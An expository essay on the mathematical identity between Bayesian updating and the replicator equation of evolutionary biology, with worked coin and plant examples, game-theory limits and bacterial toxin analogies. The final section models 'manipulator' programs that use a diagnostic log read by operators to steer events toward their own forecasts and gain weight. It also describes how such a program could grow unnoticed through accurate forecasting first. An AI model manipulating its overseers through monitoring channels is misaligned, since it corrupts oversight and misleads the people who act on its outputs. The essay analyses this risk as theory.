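# When Bayesian updating acts like natural selection among hypotheses that can influence their own data

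## What do Bayes' rule and natural selection have in common?

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, describes how to revise beliefs when new evidence arrives. The replicator equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how the make-up of a population changes under natural selection. They are the same formula with different names for the quantities. A hypothesis gains credibility, as a type of organism gains numbers, in proportion to how well it does compared with the average. For a learner that only watches the world, this identity is mainly useful for carrying theorems between statistics and biology. But when a hypothesis can affect what the learner observes next, the formula might favour it for changing the evidence rather than for predicting it.

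### Hypotheses, weights and scores

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns probabilities to the next observation. "This coin lands heads 80% of the time" is a hypothesis, and so is a program that prints a weather forecast every morning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a probability of being right, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A hypothesis's probability before an observation is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. A hypothesis's weight is its current probability.

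The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to what happened. The 80% hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.8 if the coin above comes up heads and 0.2 if it comes up tails. Despite the name, the likelihood is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying and rescaling:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The average counts each hypothesis in proportion to its weight, and dividing by it keeps the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. A learner who needs a single forecast can average the hypotheses' forecasts using the same weights. This pooled forecast is called the mixture, and the marginal likelihood is the probability that the mixture gave to what happened. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it gave the event a higher probability than the mixture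 did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one.

It is often easier to work with logarithms. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Probabilities are at most 1, so the score is at most 0, and higher is better. (Many statisticians put a minus sign in front and treat the result as a penalty; Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both conventions are in use.) In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a matter of addition:

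log of new weight = log of old weight + (log score of the hypothesis − log score of the mixture)

Scores add up over a long record, so a hypothesis's weight depends on its prior and on how far its total score is above or below the mixture's.

Under the log score, forecasters can also expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. A forecaster who announces 80% will average about −0.50 per toss, using natural logarithms. Announcing 50% lowers the average to −0.69, and announcing 20% lowers it to −1.33. Overstating the probability also lowers the score, with a forecast of 90% averaging −0.54. Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper", and Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result for the log score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. A forecast's average shortfall from the best possible score is a quantity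 from information theory called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) sets out. It is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The penalty is largest when something happens that a forecast had given a very low probability, and a forecast that gave it zero probability loses all its weight at once.

### The replicator equation

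Consider a large population made of several types that breed true, such as strains of a bacterium or varieties of an annual plant. The fitness of a type is the average number of descendants that each of its members leaves. From one generation to the next, each type's share of the population changes as follows:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

This is the discrete replicator equation. Types with above-average fitness take up more of the population and types with below-average fitness take up less. In symbols, with xᵢ for the share of type i, wᵢ for its fitness and w̄ for the mean fitness, and with E for the evidence and Hᵢ for hypothesis i, the two rules are:

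Replicator equation: xᵢ′ = xᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

Bayes' rule: P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, laid out the correspondence as a dictionary, which reads, with slight changes of wording:

| Natural selection | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| Share of a type | Prior of a hypothesis |
| Fitness | Likelihood |
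| Mean fitness | Marginal likelihood (the mixture's probability for what happened) |
| Share in the next generation | Posterior |

### One example, worked both ways

A learner draws a coin from a bag that holds three kinds in equal numbers. The three kinds land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The learner does not know which kind the coin is, so they give each a prior of one third. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails.

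In the population version, an annual plant has three varieties, with 1,000 plants of each. In a wet year, the varieties leave on average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 descendants per plant. In a dry year, the figures are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two years are wet and the third is dry.

| | Start | Heads / wet | Heads / wet | Tails / dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or share of the 0.2 type | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.043 | 0.112 |
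| Weight or share of the 0.5 type | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.439 |
| Weight or share of the 0.8 type | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.688 | 0.449 |
| Mixture's probability for the event, or mean fitness | – | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.306 |
| Plants of the three varieties | 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 200; 500; 800 | 40; 250; 640 | 32; 125; 128 |

The same numbers apply to both problems. After two heads the 0.8 coin is well ahead, but its probability of tails is only 0.2, so the single tails removes most of its lead and the fair coin ends almost level with it. The log scores give the same answer. Over the three tosses the 0.8 coin scored −2.06 and the mixture −2.35, a lead of 0.30. Multiplying the 0.8 coin's initial weight of one third by e^0.30, which is about 1.35, gives its final weight of 0.45.

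The plants have nearly died out, falling from 3,000 to 285, yet each variety's share exactly equals its posterior probability. If every variety had left ten times as many descendants each year, 285,000 plants would have been alive at the end, in the same proportions. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) writes fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment but not on the type. This factor determines whether the whole population grows or shrinks, but it cancels when fitness is divided by mean fitness, so it doesn't affect how the types' shares change.

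Biologists distinguish absolute fitness, success measured on its own, from relative fitness, success compared with the rest of the population. The replicator equation depends only on relative fitness, and so does Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that forecasts poorly gains weight if the others forecast worse, and even a good hypothesis gains nothing from an event that all of them forecast equally well.

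### The continuous form

Biologists more often write the replicator equation for a population that changes smoothly over time. In that form, the growth rate of the logarithm of a type's share equals its excess fitness:

d(log xᵢ)/dt = fᵢ − f̄

Here fᵢ is the fitness of type i and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. Fitness is now a growth rate rather than a number of descendants, so its counterpart in Bayesian learning is the log-likelihood, or log score. Pathiraja and Wacker (2025), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, describe how the equation reproduces a single application of Bayes' rule. If a population starts at the prior and each type's fitness is fixed at its log-likelihood, running the equation for exactly one unit of time takes the population to the posterior.

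In the coin example, the three fitnesses are the log scores over all three tosses: −3.44, −2.08 and −2.06. They initially average −2.53, so the log shares begin to change at rates of −0.92, +0.45 and +0.47. The shares are about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 halfway through, and 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45 at the end. As the worst hypothesis loses share, the average rises to −2.22. This shrinks the fair coin's advantage over the average from 0.45 to 0.14, although its own score has not changed.

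The continuous form also shows that only differences in fitness matter. Adding the same amount to every fitness raises the average by that amount too, so every growth rate stays the same. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) use this property to analyse two-player games in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, and point out that, in Bayesian terms, a common term in the fitnesses multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, which drops out of the posterior. Only the ratios between likelihoods affect the update. For any two hypotheses, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights grows at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness, regardless of the other hypotheses.

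### Who noticed the identity

Biologists had linked selection with information long before anyone matched the two equations. Bettencourt and colleagues begin their history with the population geneticist Motoo Kimura, who argued in the 1960s that natural selection accumulates genetic information. In 2009, Marc Harper, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, independently published the match between the equations. Bettencourt and colleagues name Harper as the first to establish it, as far as they know, but Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry credit both in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (2019), as does Iacovacci in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026).

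Shalizi had noticed the parallel between Bayes' rule and natural selection in 2003, according to the blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009). At a statistics seminar that year, a speaker described a way of combining prediction rules in which each rule's weight fell exponentially with the number of errors it had made. Shalizi saw that a very large population of competing programs would behave the same way if programs with fewer errors left more copies and nothing ever mutated. The next day he realised that the argument also worked for Bayes' rule, with likelihood in place of the error count.

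By then, some computer methods for Bayesian learning already used a process like reproduction with selection. A particle filter keeps a large sample of candidate hypotheses and, after each observation, copies some and discards others at random, with those that predicted it better more likely to be copied. Pathiraja and Wacker note that work connecting such methods with genetic models came before 2009. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) later showed an equivalence between particle filters and the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of inheritance in a population of limited size.

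### Which hypotheses survive when all of them are wrong

Many classic results on Bayesian learning assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered and that the observations are independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped both assumptions and used the analogy with natural selection to study which hypotheses gain weight.

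The answer depends on each hypothesis's divergence rate, which is its long-run shortfall in log score per observation. The shortfall is the log score that the true probabilities would have earned minus the log score that the hypothesis earned. Shalizi assumes that the average shortfall per observation converges as the record grows. Under some further conditions on the prior, the weight of each hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence rate minus the lowest one available. The weight ends up concentrated on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth in long-run log score, even if none of them is very close.

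In the bag-of-coins example, suppose the coin in hand actually lands heads 60% of the time, so all three hypotheses are false. The divergence rates are about 0.38 for the 0.2 coin, 0.02 for the fair coin and 0.10 for the 0.8 coin. The fair coin is the least wrong and will take over. If the 0.8 coin and the fair coin start with equal weight, then after 100 tosses with 60 heads the 0.8 coin has about 1/4,700 of the fair coin's weight.

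The further conditions are needed because some hypotheses merely repeat past data. For any record of past observations, there is a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to that exact record repeating forever. Its score is perfect until the record ends and terrible soon afterwards, but by then there is another such hypothesis that fits the longer record. In the blog post, Shalizi recalls that his first version of the proof overlooked this and implied that Bayesian learning always finds the truth. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had already shown that it does not. In 2008, Shalizi fixed the proof by requiring the prior to give very little weight to hypotheses whose early scores are a bad guide to their later ones. How little depends on the source of the data as well as the list of hypotheses, so a learner cannot check the condition by inspecting the prior alone.

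Shalizi also points out that the mixture's expected shortfall is never greater than the weighted average of its members' shortfalls, and that it falls further below that average the more their forecasts differ. On the first toss in the coin example, for instance, the three hypotheses averaged −0.84 and the mixture scored −0.69. The mixture can forecast correctly in the long run even when no hypothesis on the list is true. In Shalizi's main example, the source produces 1s only in unbroken blocks of even length, with 0s in between. Every hypothesis on the list predicts from a limited stretch of the past, and none can represent this rule exactly. The weight never settles on one hypothesis, because another with a longer memory always does better. The mixture's forecasts still converge on the true probabilities, although the learner keeps giving some probability to a lone 1 between two 0s, which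 can never occur.

All of these results assume that the hypotheses do not affect the data. In Shalizi's theorems, a source with fixed probabilities produces the observations, and the hypotheses only assign probabilities to them. The proof that honest forecasts earn the best log score assumes that the outcome's probabilities stay the same whatever the forecaster announces. This assumption is clearly reasonable for coin flips, since which hypothesis is ahead has no effect on how a coin lands. It is less obviously reasonable for a forecast that people read and act on, or for a hypothesis that is a running program whose outputs can affect the world it is supposed to predict.

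## Where does the match between them break down?

Bayesian updating is a special case of replicator dynamics. In the replicator equation, a type's fitness can depend on which other types are present and how common they are, whereas in the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's likelihood depends only on that hypothesis and the data. Bayes' rule also leaves out mutation, which would turn one hypothesis into another, and the possibility that the best type in a small population dies out by bad luck.

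### Fitness that depends on the rest of the population

Biologists call a type's fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common that type and the others are. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a hypothesis's likelihood doesn't depend on how probable it or its rivals are. For this reason Harper describes Bayesian inference as formally a special case of the replicator equation, and Shalizi calls it an "extra simple case".

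Suppose two varieties of a plant, A and B, suffer from pests that specialise in whichever variety is more common. Each variety's fitness is 1.5 minus its own share of the population. If A starts with 90% of the population, its fitness is 0.6 and B's is 1.4, so A falls to 79% after one generation and 68% after two. The gap in fitness shrinks as the shares even out, and the varieties settle at half each. If instead each variety's fitness is 0.5 plus its own share, perhaps because common plants attract more pollinators, whichever variety starts ahead takes over.

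Neither pattern can occur when the likelihoods don't depend on the weights, because a hypothesis with a steady advantage then ends up with nearly all the weight from any starting weight above zero.

Some of the mathematics of learning still applies to frequency-dependent populations. An evolutionarily stable state is a mix of types that selection restores after a small disturbance, such as the even split between A and B. Harper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between such a state and a population near it shrinks with every generation. In the pest example, the divergence falls from 0.51 to 0.21 and then to 0.07. A Bayesian learner's forecasts can approach the true probabilities in a similar way, but the population approaches a balance among its own types.

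Frequency dependence can improve a learner whose model is wrong. Pathiraja and Wacker studied how to estimate a moving quantity from noisy observations. They gave each candidate estimate a fitness that depended partly on the data and partly on how the candidate compared with the population average. Including the second part makes the result differ from the Bayesian answer. They then added an unknown constant bias to the quantity's motion in a simple linear model. Infinitely many settings of the fitness function minimised the long-run error, but only one also gave an uncertainty estimate equal to the actual error. In most cases, that setting was frequency-dependent.

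### Why no hypothesis can win on every outcome

In the earlier coin example, each plant variety's fitness in a wet year and its fitness in a dry year added up to 1, as the probabilities of heads and tails must. Real plants don't have this constraint. A variety that left 0.9 descendants in both kinds of year would beat the other three every time. No hypothesis about a coin can have this advantage, because giving heads a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for tails.

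Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this point for two-player games. They start with a payoff table that has a row for each of a player's strategies and a column for each action the opponent might take. The standard replicator equation uses a strategy's expected payoff as its fitness. For this to be Bayesian updating, each row has to work as a forecast of the opponent's action, with the payoffs equal to the logarithms of the forecast probabilities. The expected payoff is then an expected log score:

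fitness of strategy i = Σₖ yₖ ln pᵢ(k)

Here yₖ is the probability that the opponent takes action k, and pᵢ(k) is the probability that strategy i, read as a hypothesis, gives to that action. The payoffs don't have to start as logarithms of probabilities. Adding the same amount to every entry in a column leaves the growth rates unchanged, so it is enough if some set of column adjustments turns every row into the logarithms of a forecast's probabilities.

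No adjustment works when one strategy dominates another, meaning it does at least as well against every action and better against at least one. Each adjustment affects both rows equally, so the dominating strategy still has at least as much probability in every column and more in at least one. Its probabilities therefore add up to more than the other strategy's, and the two totals cannot both be 1.

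In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. With one common set of payoffs, defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. As a forecast of the other player's action, "defect" would have to assign e² (about 7.4) times as much probability to cooperation as "cooperate" does, and e (about 2.7) times as much to defection. If the probabilities for "cooperate" add up to 1, those for "defect" add up to more than 2.7, but they must also add up to 1.

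The translation works for the Stag Hunt, which has no dominant strategy. Hunting stag earns 5 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. In Bayesian terms, "stag" is the hypothesis that the other player will hunt stag with probability 96%, and "hare" is the hypothesis that this probability is 13%.

When a player has only two strategies, dominance is the only obstacle to the translation. With three or more, the translation can fail even if no strategy or mix of strategies dominates another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a game with rows (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). After conversion to probabilities, the average of the first two rows would be 1.54 times the third row for each of the first two actions and equal to it for the last. This is impossible because the probabilities in the average and in the third row must both sum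 to 1.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a different way of making games Bayesian, which Nihat Ay and Ionas Erb introduced in 2005. This method treats each strategy's row of payoffs as a predicted count of the opponent's actions and scores the row by the log-likelihood of those counts. A row with larger payoffs predicts more actions, and every predicted action lowers the score, so the dominant strategy loses. Players end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma but defecting in the Harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant strategy and benefits everyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the Bayesian version as the more rational one.

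### How steering loosens the limit

A hypothesis cannot beat its rivals on every outcome, but its average score also depends on how often each outcome occurs. The formula for expected log score assumes that the outcome probabilities yₖ are the same for every hypothesis and that no hypothesis can change them. A hypothesis that can change them may raise its average score by making the outcomes to which it assigns high probability more frequent.

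Suppose one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 99% and a rival gives it 50%. The first hypothesis gains 0.68 in log score relative to its rival when the coin lands heads, and loses 3.91 when it lands tails. With a fair coin, it loses 1.61 per toss on average. It breaks even only if the coin lands heads about 85% of the time.

Suppose the first hypothesis is a program whose outputs affect the coin and make it land heads 99% of the time. The program now gains 0.64 per toss on average. Its forecast is the same as before and it would still lose heavily on tails, but tails hardly ever comes up. If the program could prevent tails entirely, it would beat its rival on every toss, because the rival would still assign half its probability to tails.

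Influence of this kind can also make a Bayesian learner frequency-dependent, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Suppose people act on the mixture's forecast, so that the chance of heads rises steadily from 50% when the 99% hypothesis has no weight to 99% when it has all of it. The chance of heads reaches the break-even point of 85% when the hypothesis has about 72% of the weight. The hypothesis tends to gain weight above that level and lose it to its rival below it. This resembles the pollinator example, in which whichever variety starts ahead takes over.

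### Mutation

To include mutation, biologists use the replicator–mutator equation:

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼ Qⱼᵢ / w̄

Here Qⱼᵢ is the fraction of type j's offspring that belong to type i. Selection first changes the shares exactly as Bayes' rule would, and mutation then moves some of each type's share to the others.

In the coin example, the three varieties had shares of 0.04, 0.27 and 0.69 after two wet years. Suppose 10% of each variety's offspring then mutate, split evenly between the other two varieties. The shares become 0.09, 0.28 and 0.63, and after the dry year they are 0.21, 0.42 and 0.38. Without mutation, they would have been 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45. Mutation kept the rarest variety common enough to recover quickly when conditions changed.

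*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) showed that a Bayesian learner would do the same calculation if they thought someone might swap the coin between tosses. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and the learner sees only noisy evidence of it. The population's shares match the probabilities the learner assigns to the next state before seeing the next observation. If fitness is frequency-dependent, however, the likelihood still has to depend on the whole population.

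Akyıldız argues that evolution of this kind is closer to tracking than to learning. Under mild conditions, a learner who expects the state to keep changing forgets old evidence exponentially fast. A population with mutation may therefore reflect only recent environments.

Iacovacci argues that the Bayesian analogy breaks down at mutation. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as Bayesian, since inference in a hidden Markov model uses Bayes' rule at every observation. But Iacovacci mainly considers environments that never change, where the match is awkward. The best type stays the same, yet some of its offspring keep mutating into worse ones. The Bayesian counterpart is a learner who always expects the coin to be swapped, although it never is, and so never becomes certain which coin it is.

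### Mutations as natural experiments

Iacovacci proposes that evolution is better understood as causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. When an asexual parent has a mutant offspring, the two share nearly all their genes and live in the same environment. The parent therefore serves as the control and the offspring as the treated subject, and the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's effect.

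From this, Iacovacci derives a formula for the change in mean fitness from one generation to the next:

change in w̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which is larger when fitness varies more across the population. The second is the effect of mutation, where τ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes in a given type's offspring. For example, suppose a population is split evenly between types with fitness 1 and 2, and a tenth of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type. Selection raises mean fitness by 0.17 and mutation lowers it by 0.07, for a net rise from 1.5 to 1.6.

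The causal reading requires that treating one subject not affect the outcome for another, a condition called no interference. A vaccine trial can violate this condition because vaccinating some people can protect others who were not vaccinated. Frequency-dependent fitness also violates it, because a mutation in one plant changes the make-up of the population, which changes the fitness of plants that did not mutate.

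Iacovacci argues that the formula holds approximately when fitness depends only weakly on the population's make-up, with an error proportional to the square of the mutation rate. This error estimate seems too low, because selection changes the population's make-up even without mutation. In the pest example above, mean fitness rises by 0.15 in the first generation without any mutation, while the formula gives 0.08. The approximation therefore also requires that selection change the population slowly, or that fitness depend very little on the population's make-up.

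The no-interference condition is also useful for describing what changes when hypotheses can affect their data. A hypothesis that assigns heads a 20% chance has an average log score of −0.92 per toss with a fair coin. If another hypothesis makes the coin land heads 99% of the time, that average falls to −1.60, even though the forecast is the same.

### Finite populations

The replicator equation treats a population as infinitely large. The Wright–Fisher model instead draws each generation of a finite population at random, with each type's probability equal to the share that the replicator equation predicts. The shares therefore drift even when every type is equally fit. But Bayesian updating never changes the ratio of weights between two hypotheses that always make the same forecast.

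Drift matters most for rare types. Suppose one plant in a population of 1,000 belongs to a variety that leaves 1% more offspring than the rest. Under the replicator equation, its descendants make up half the population after about 700 generations. In the Wright–Fisher model, the variety has only about a 2% chance of taking over, because it usually dies out within a few generations.

The equivalence with particle filters that Czégel and colleagues describe suggests that losing good hypotheses by chance is a weaker departure from Bayes' rule than frequency dependence. A particle filter with few samples also loses good hypotheses this way, but its estimates approach the exact Bayesian answer as the number of samples grows. A finite population under simple selection can therefore be seen as a noisy approximation to Bayesian updating. A larger population would reduce the noise but would not remove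 frequency dependence.

Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) used the same equivalence in *From Bayes to Darwin* to ask how evolution might begin. In their computational model, Darwinian evolution emerges among individual units when selection favours groups of units for how well they carry out inference.

### Is evolution a form of inference?

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, argues that natural selection is literally Bayesian inference, because any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition and many standard models of natural selection have the form of Bayes' rule. The paper is partly a response to the biologist Steven Frank, who had accepted the resemblance but said it had "never developed into a coherent framework" that helped to explain selection. Campbell replies that the match lets biologists borrow results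 from statistics, machine learning and control theory.

Shalizi draws the connection in the other direction, saying that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. Iacovacci agrees and points out that the equation describes any process of proportional growth in which the shares must add up to 1. Many such processes have nothing to do with evidence.

The shared formula is weak support for Campbell's claim, because any single step of selection can be written as a Bayesian update. If individuals of one type leave 2 descendants each and those of another leave 3, we can divide both numbers by 10 and call the results the probabilities that two hypotheses gave to some event. The update then gives the correct population shares, but the "event" only relabels what happened to the population. We can even avoid the dominance result in a similar way, by adding an imaginary action that no opponent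 ever takes and assigning the weaker strategy's spare probability to it.

Inference in the usual sense requires each hypothesis to divide a fixed total of probability among all the possible outcomes, so assigning more to one outcome means assigning less to others. Some organisms face a similar trade-off. A plant with a fixed stock of resources might divide it between seeds suited to wet years and seeds suited to dry ones, and selection among such plants closely matches Bayesian learning. But other organisms can improve in every environment at once, or gain by changing how well their rivals do.

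It is therefore safer to argue in Shalizi's direction, from the replicator equation to Bayes' rule. Any result that holds for the replicator equation in general also holds for Bayes' rule, but guarantees that a Bayesian learner will settle on the best available hypothesis do not extend to populations where a type's fitness depends on how common each type is.

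## How can a hypothesis gain by changing the data it is scored on?

In the coin example above, a program gained weight without changing its forecast because its outputs made heads more likely. The example assumed that the outputs had this helpful effect. There is a more general argument that updating by Bayes' rule on a large list of programs will tend to select such programs, even if nobody designed them to influence anything, and will favour programs that bring about events to which their rivals assign low probability.

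### A diagnostic log that people read

Suppose a learner's hypotheses are programs. In each round, every program forecasts the next observation, and the learner then updates the programs' weights. Each program can also write text to a diagnostic log, which operators use to monitor the system. The learner never scores this text. The log is a side channel, meaning a route other than the official forecast by which a hypothesis can affect the world.

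The operators read the log and pay more attention to entries from programs with more weight, because those programs have the most influence on the mixture. If one program's entries contain stock tips, a reader who acts on a tip may move a price that the learner is about to forecast.

To gain weight, a program has to forecast better than the mixture, so it gains nothing from text that makes the price easier for every program to forecast. *Partial Agency* describes this free-rider problem for the parts of a neural network. A program can gain weight if its text leads readers to do something to which its rivals gave a low probability and it gave a higher one. A manipulator is a program whose outputs change later observations in a way that raises its own weight, and the term does not imply intention.

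To gain weight this way, a program needs text that moves the market toward its own forecasts. If its text disturbs the market but its forecasts are the same as everyone else's, the disturbance lowers its score as much as theirs. If it forecasts an unlikely event without making that event likelier, it loses weight as usual. In a long list of programs, a few might happen to have text and forecasts that fit together. Bayes' rule then raises their weight because their forecasts are accurate, as it would for any other program.

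### The toxic-gas gene

Natural selection can favour a gene that harms every member of a species, provided that it harms carriers less than non-carriers. For example, a gene could make its carriers give off a gas that is toxic to everyone, but slightly less toxic to the carriers.

As an invented example, suppose a fraction q of the population carries the gene. Carriers leave 1.2 − 0.5q descendants each, and the others leave 1.2 − 0.6q. Carriers always do better, so the gene spreads. Without the gene, the population grows by 20% a generation. It starts to shrink when about 35% of its members are carriers, and once they all are, it shrinks by 30% a generation.

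The essay *Evolving to Extinction* describes a real gene with a similar effect. Some male mice carry a gene variant on the Y chromosome that makes them father only sons, all of whom inherit it. The variant leaves twice as many copies per generation as the normal version, even as females become scarce. The essay mentions a speculation that selection between groups of mice has kept the variant rare, and suggests that it would wipe out a species that bred as a single population.

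Bayesian learning has no counterpart to extinction. The weights always add up to 1, so a learner keeps updating in the same way even if all its hypotheses come to predict badly.

### How much a manipulator gains

A simple model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of the sizes involved. A manipulator has weight w. In each round, its log entry urges readers to bring about a certain event, and with probability w they do. If they ignore the entry, the event happens anyway with probability u. The event's overall probability is therefore:

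p = w + (1 − w)u

The manipulator forecasts exactly p, while all its rivals forecast u. Its average gain in log score over a rival, per round, is:

gain = p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln(1 − w)

The first term is positive and comes from the rounds in which the event happens, while the second is negative and comes from the rounds in which it doesn't. Both are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities. A lead of 1 nat multiplies the ratio between two hypotheses' weights by e, about 2.7.

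| Rivals' probability for the event (u) | Gain at w = 1% | Gain at w = 10% | Gain at w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 | 0.13 |
| 1/8 | 0.00034 | 0.030 | 0.54 |
| 1/100 | 0.0038 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.016 | 0.37 | 2.76 |

A manipulator gains more by bringing about events that its rivals give a low probability. At a weight of 1%, it gains about eleven times as much from an event that its rivals give a 1 in 100 chance as from one they give a 1 in 8 chance. In the model, both events are equally easy to bring about, which is often unrealistic. Readers may well be less willing to do something outlandish, which would limit how much a manipulator could gain from rarer events.

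A manipulator with little weight gains slowly. When w is much smaller than u, the gain is roughly w²(1 − u)/(2u), so a manipulator with a tenth of the weight gains about a hundredth as much. More weight helps a manipulator because readers act on its entries more often, and because its forecast for the event is further above its rivals', so it gains more each time the event happens.

Suppose u is 1/8 and every round brings exactly the average gain. A manipulator then needs about 1,100 rounds to go from 1% of the weight to 2%, but only about 20 to go from 10% to 50%. If it is one of 10,000 hypotheses with equal priors, it starts at 0.01% and needs about 14 million rounds to reach half the weight. This seriously limits the argument, because a ready-made manipulator will probably have a very small prior in any list long enough to contain one.

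In practice the path also depends on luck, but the manipulator is protected because its forecasts are correct. In expectation, each round leaves the ratio of its rivals' weight to its own unchanged, so a manipulator that starts at 1% has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling as low as 0.1%. If it has no other disadvantage and its rivals keep forecasting u, it will eventually take almost all the weight, with probability 1. Rivals that foresaw the readers' behaviour would also forecast p, and the gain would disappear.

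The manipulator also has to adjust its forecast to its own weight, which it could calculate from past forecasts and outcomes or estimate from how often readers had acted on its earlier entries. Without this adjustment, it does much worse. For example, when u is 1/8, the correct forecast at a weight of 50% is about 56%. A program that always forecast 56% would lose about 0.40 nats a round at a weight of 1%, and it would gain on average only at weights above about 22%.

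The slow start results from assuming that a program gets more attention as its weight grows. If an entry is instead so striking that readers act on it 10% of the time, whatever the program's weight, the gain is 0.030 nats per round from the start, and a program that begins with a millionth of the weight reaches half of it in about 460 rounds. One very persuasive entry might therefore be a greater risk for a learner's operators than a habit of reading the heaviest programs' entries first.

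### Costs and thresholds

Manipulation may also make a program's other forecasts slightly worse, because the program uses computing time on log entries that it could have used for forecasting. Suppose that this lowers its score by 0.001 nats a round, which alone would halve its weight relative to its rivals in about 700 rounds. With u at 1/8, the program gains more than this from manipulation only if its weight is above about 1.7%, so it tends to gain weight above that threshold and lose weight below it. A loss of 0.01 nats a round raises the threshold to about 5.6%.

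When the attention a hypothesis gets depends on its weight, any fixed penalty creates a threshold of this kind, because the gain shrinks towards zero as the weight does and the penalty doesn't. A manipulator that starts just below the threshold can still cross it by luck.

Bacteria that poison their competitors face the same problem. Frank (1994), in *Spatial polymorphism of bacteriocins and other allelopathic traits*, modelled competition between a strain that makes a toxin and one that the toxin kills. Making the toxin reduces the producers' maximum growth rate by a fraction a, and producers kill susceptible cells on contact at a rate g. If a is greater than g, the producers always lose. Otherwise the two strains balance when producers fill a fraction a/g of the habitat's capacity. This balance is unstable, so producers take over if they are relatively more common than at the balance point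 and die out if they are relatively rarer. For example, if making the toxin reduces growth by 20% and the killing rate is 1, producers have to fill about a fifth of the habitat to persist against a typical population of susceptible cells.

In Frank's model, the benefit of the toxin is proportional to the number of producers, so reducing the loss from producing it to a hundredth of its original value also reduces the threshold to a hundredth. In the log-score model, the benefit is roughly proportional to the square of the manipulator's weight, so the same reduction in the loss from manipulating lowers the threshold only to about a tenth. Reducing the loss therefore helps rare manipulators less than it helps rare toxin producers.

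Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*. In their model, a rare strain with a toxin can invade an established community only if it could also invade without the toxin. While the strain is rare, its toxin has almost no effect on the residents, but making it still uses the strain's resources.

They then tested the prediction with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They added the sugar alcohol sorbitol to the growth medium and, in some tests, used a resident strain they had engineered to be unable to feed on it, so that the invading strain had its own food source. The invader failed, with or without a toxin, when the residents could also use sorbitol. When only the invader could use it, it established itself, and it displaced the residents if it also made the toxin.

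A hypothesis could get past its threshold in a similar way, by first gaining weight through accurate forecasts alone. Suppose a program forecasts some unrelated part of the data slightly better than its rivals, gaining 0.01 nats a round. It will then grow from 1% of the weight to 10% within about 240 rounds, even if nobody reads its log entries. At 10%, with u at 1/8, its entries add another 0.030 nats a round, three times what it gains from better forecasting. The most likely manipulator is therefore a good forecaster whose other outputs happen to affect the data, and its good record would make it hard to recognise.

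Experiments also suggest that rare producers do better when their toxin stays close to them. Libberton, Horsburgh and Brockhurst (2015), in *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution*, describe earlier work in which toxin-producing *E. coli* could invade from a starting frequency of 0.001 on agar plates but needed 0.1 in shaken broth. On a plate, producers grow in clusters and the toxin builds up around them. In their own experiments, Libberton and colleagues introduced one species of *Staphylococcus* into populations of another and moved the bacteria to fresh plates every day for a week. No invasion succeeded when the researchers mixed the bacteria at each move. Invasions were more successful when the researchers preserved the spatial pattern, particularly for toxin producers.

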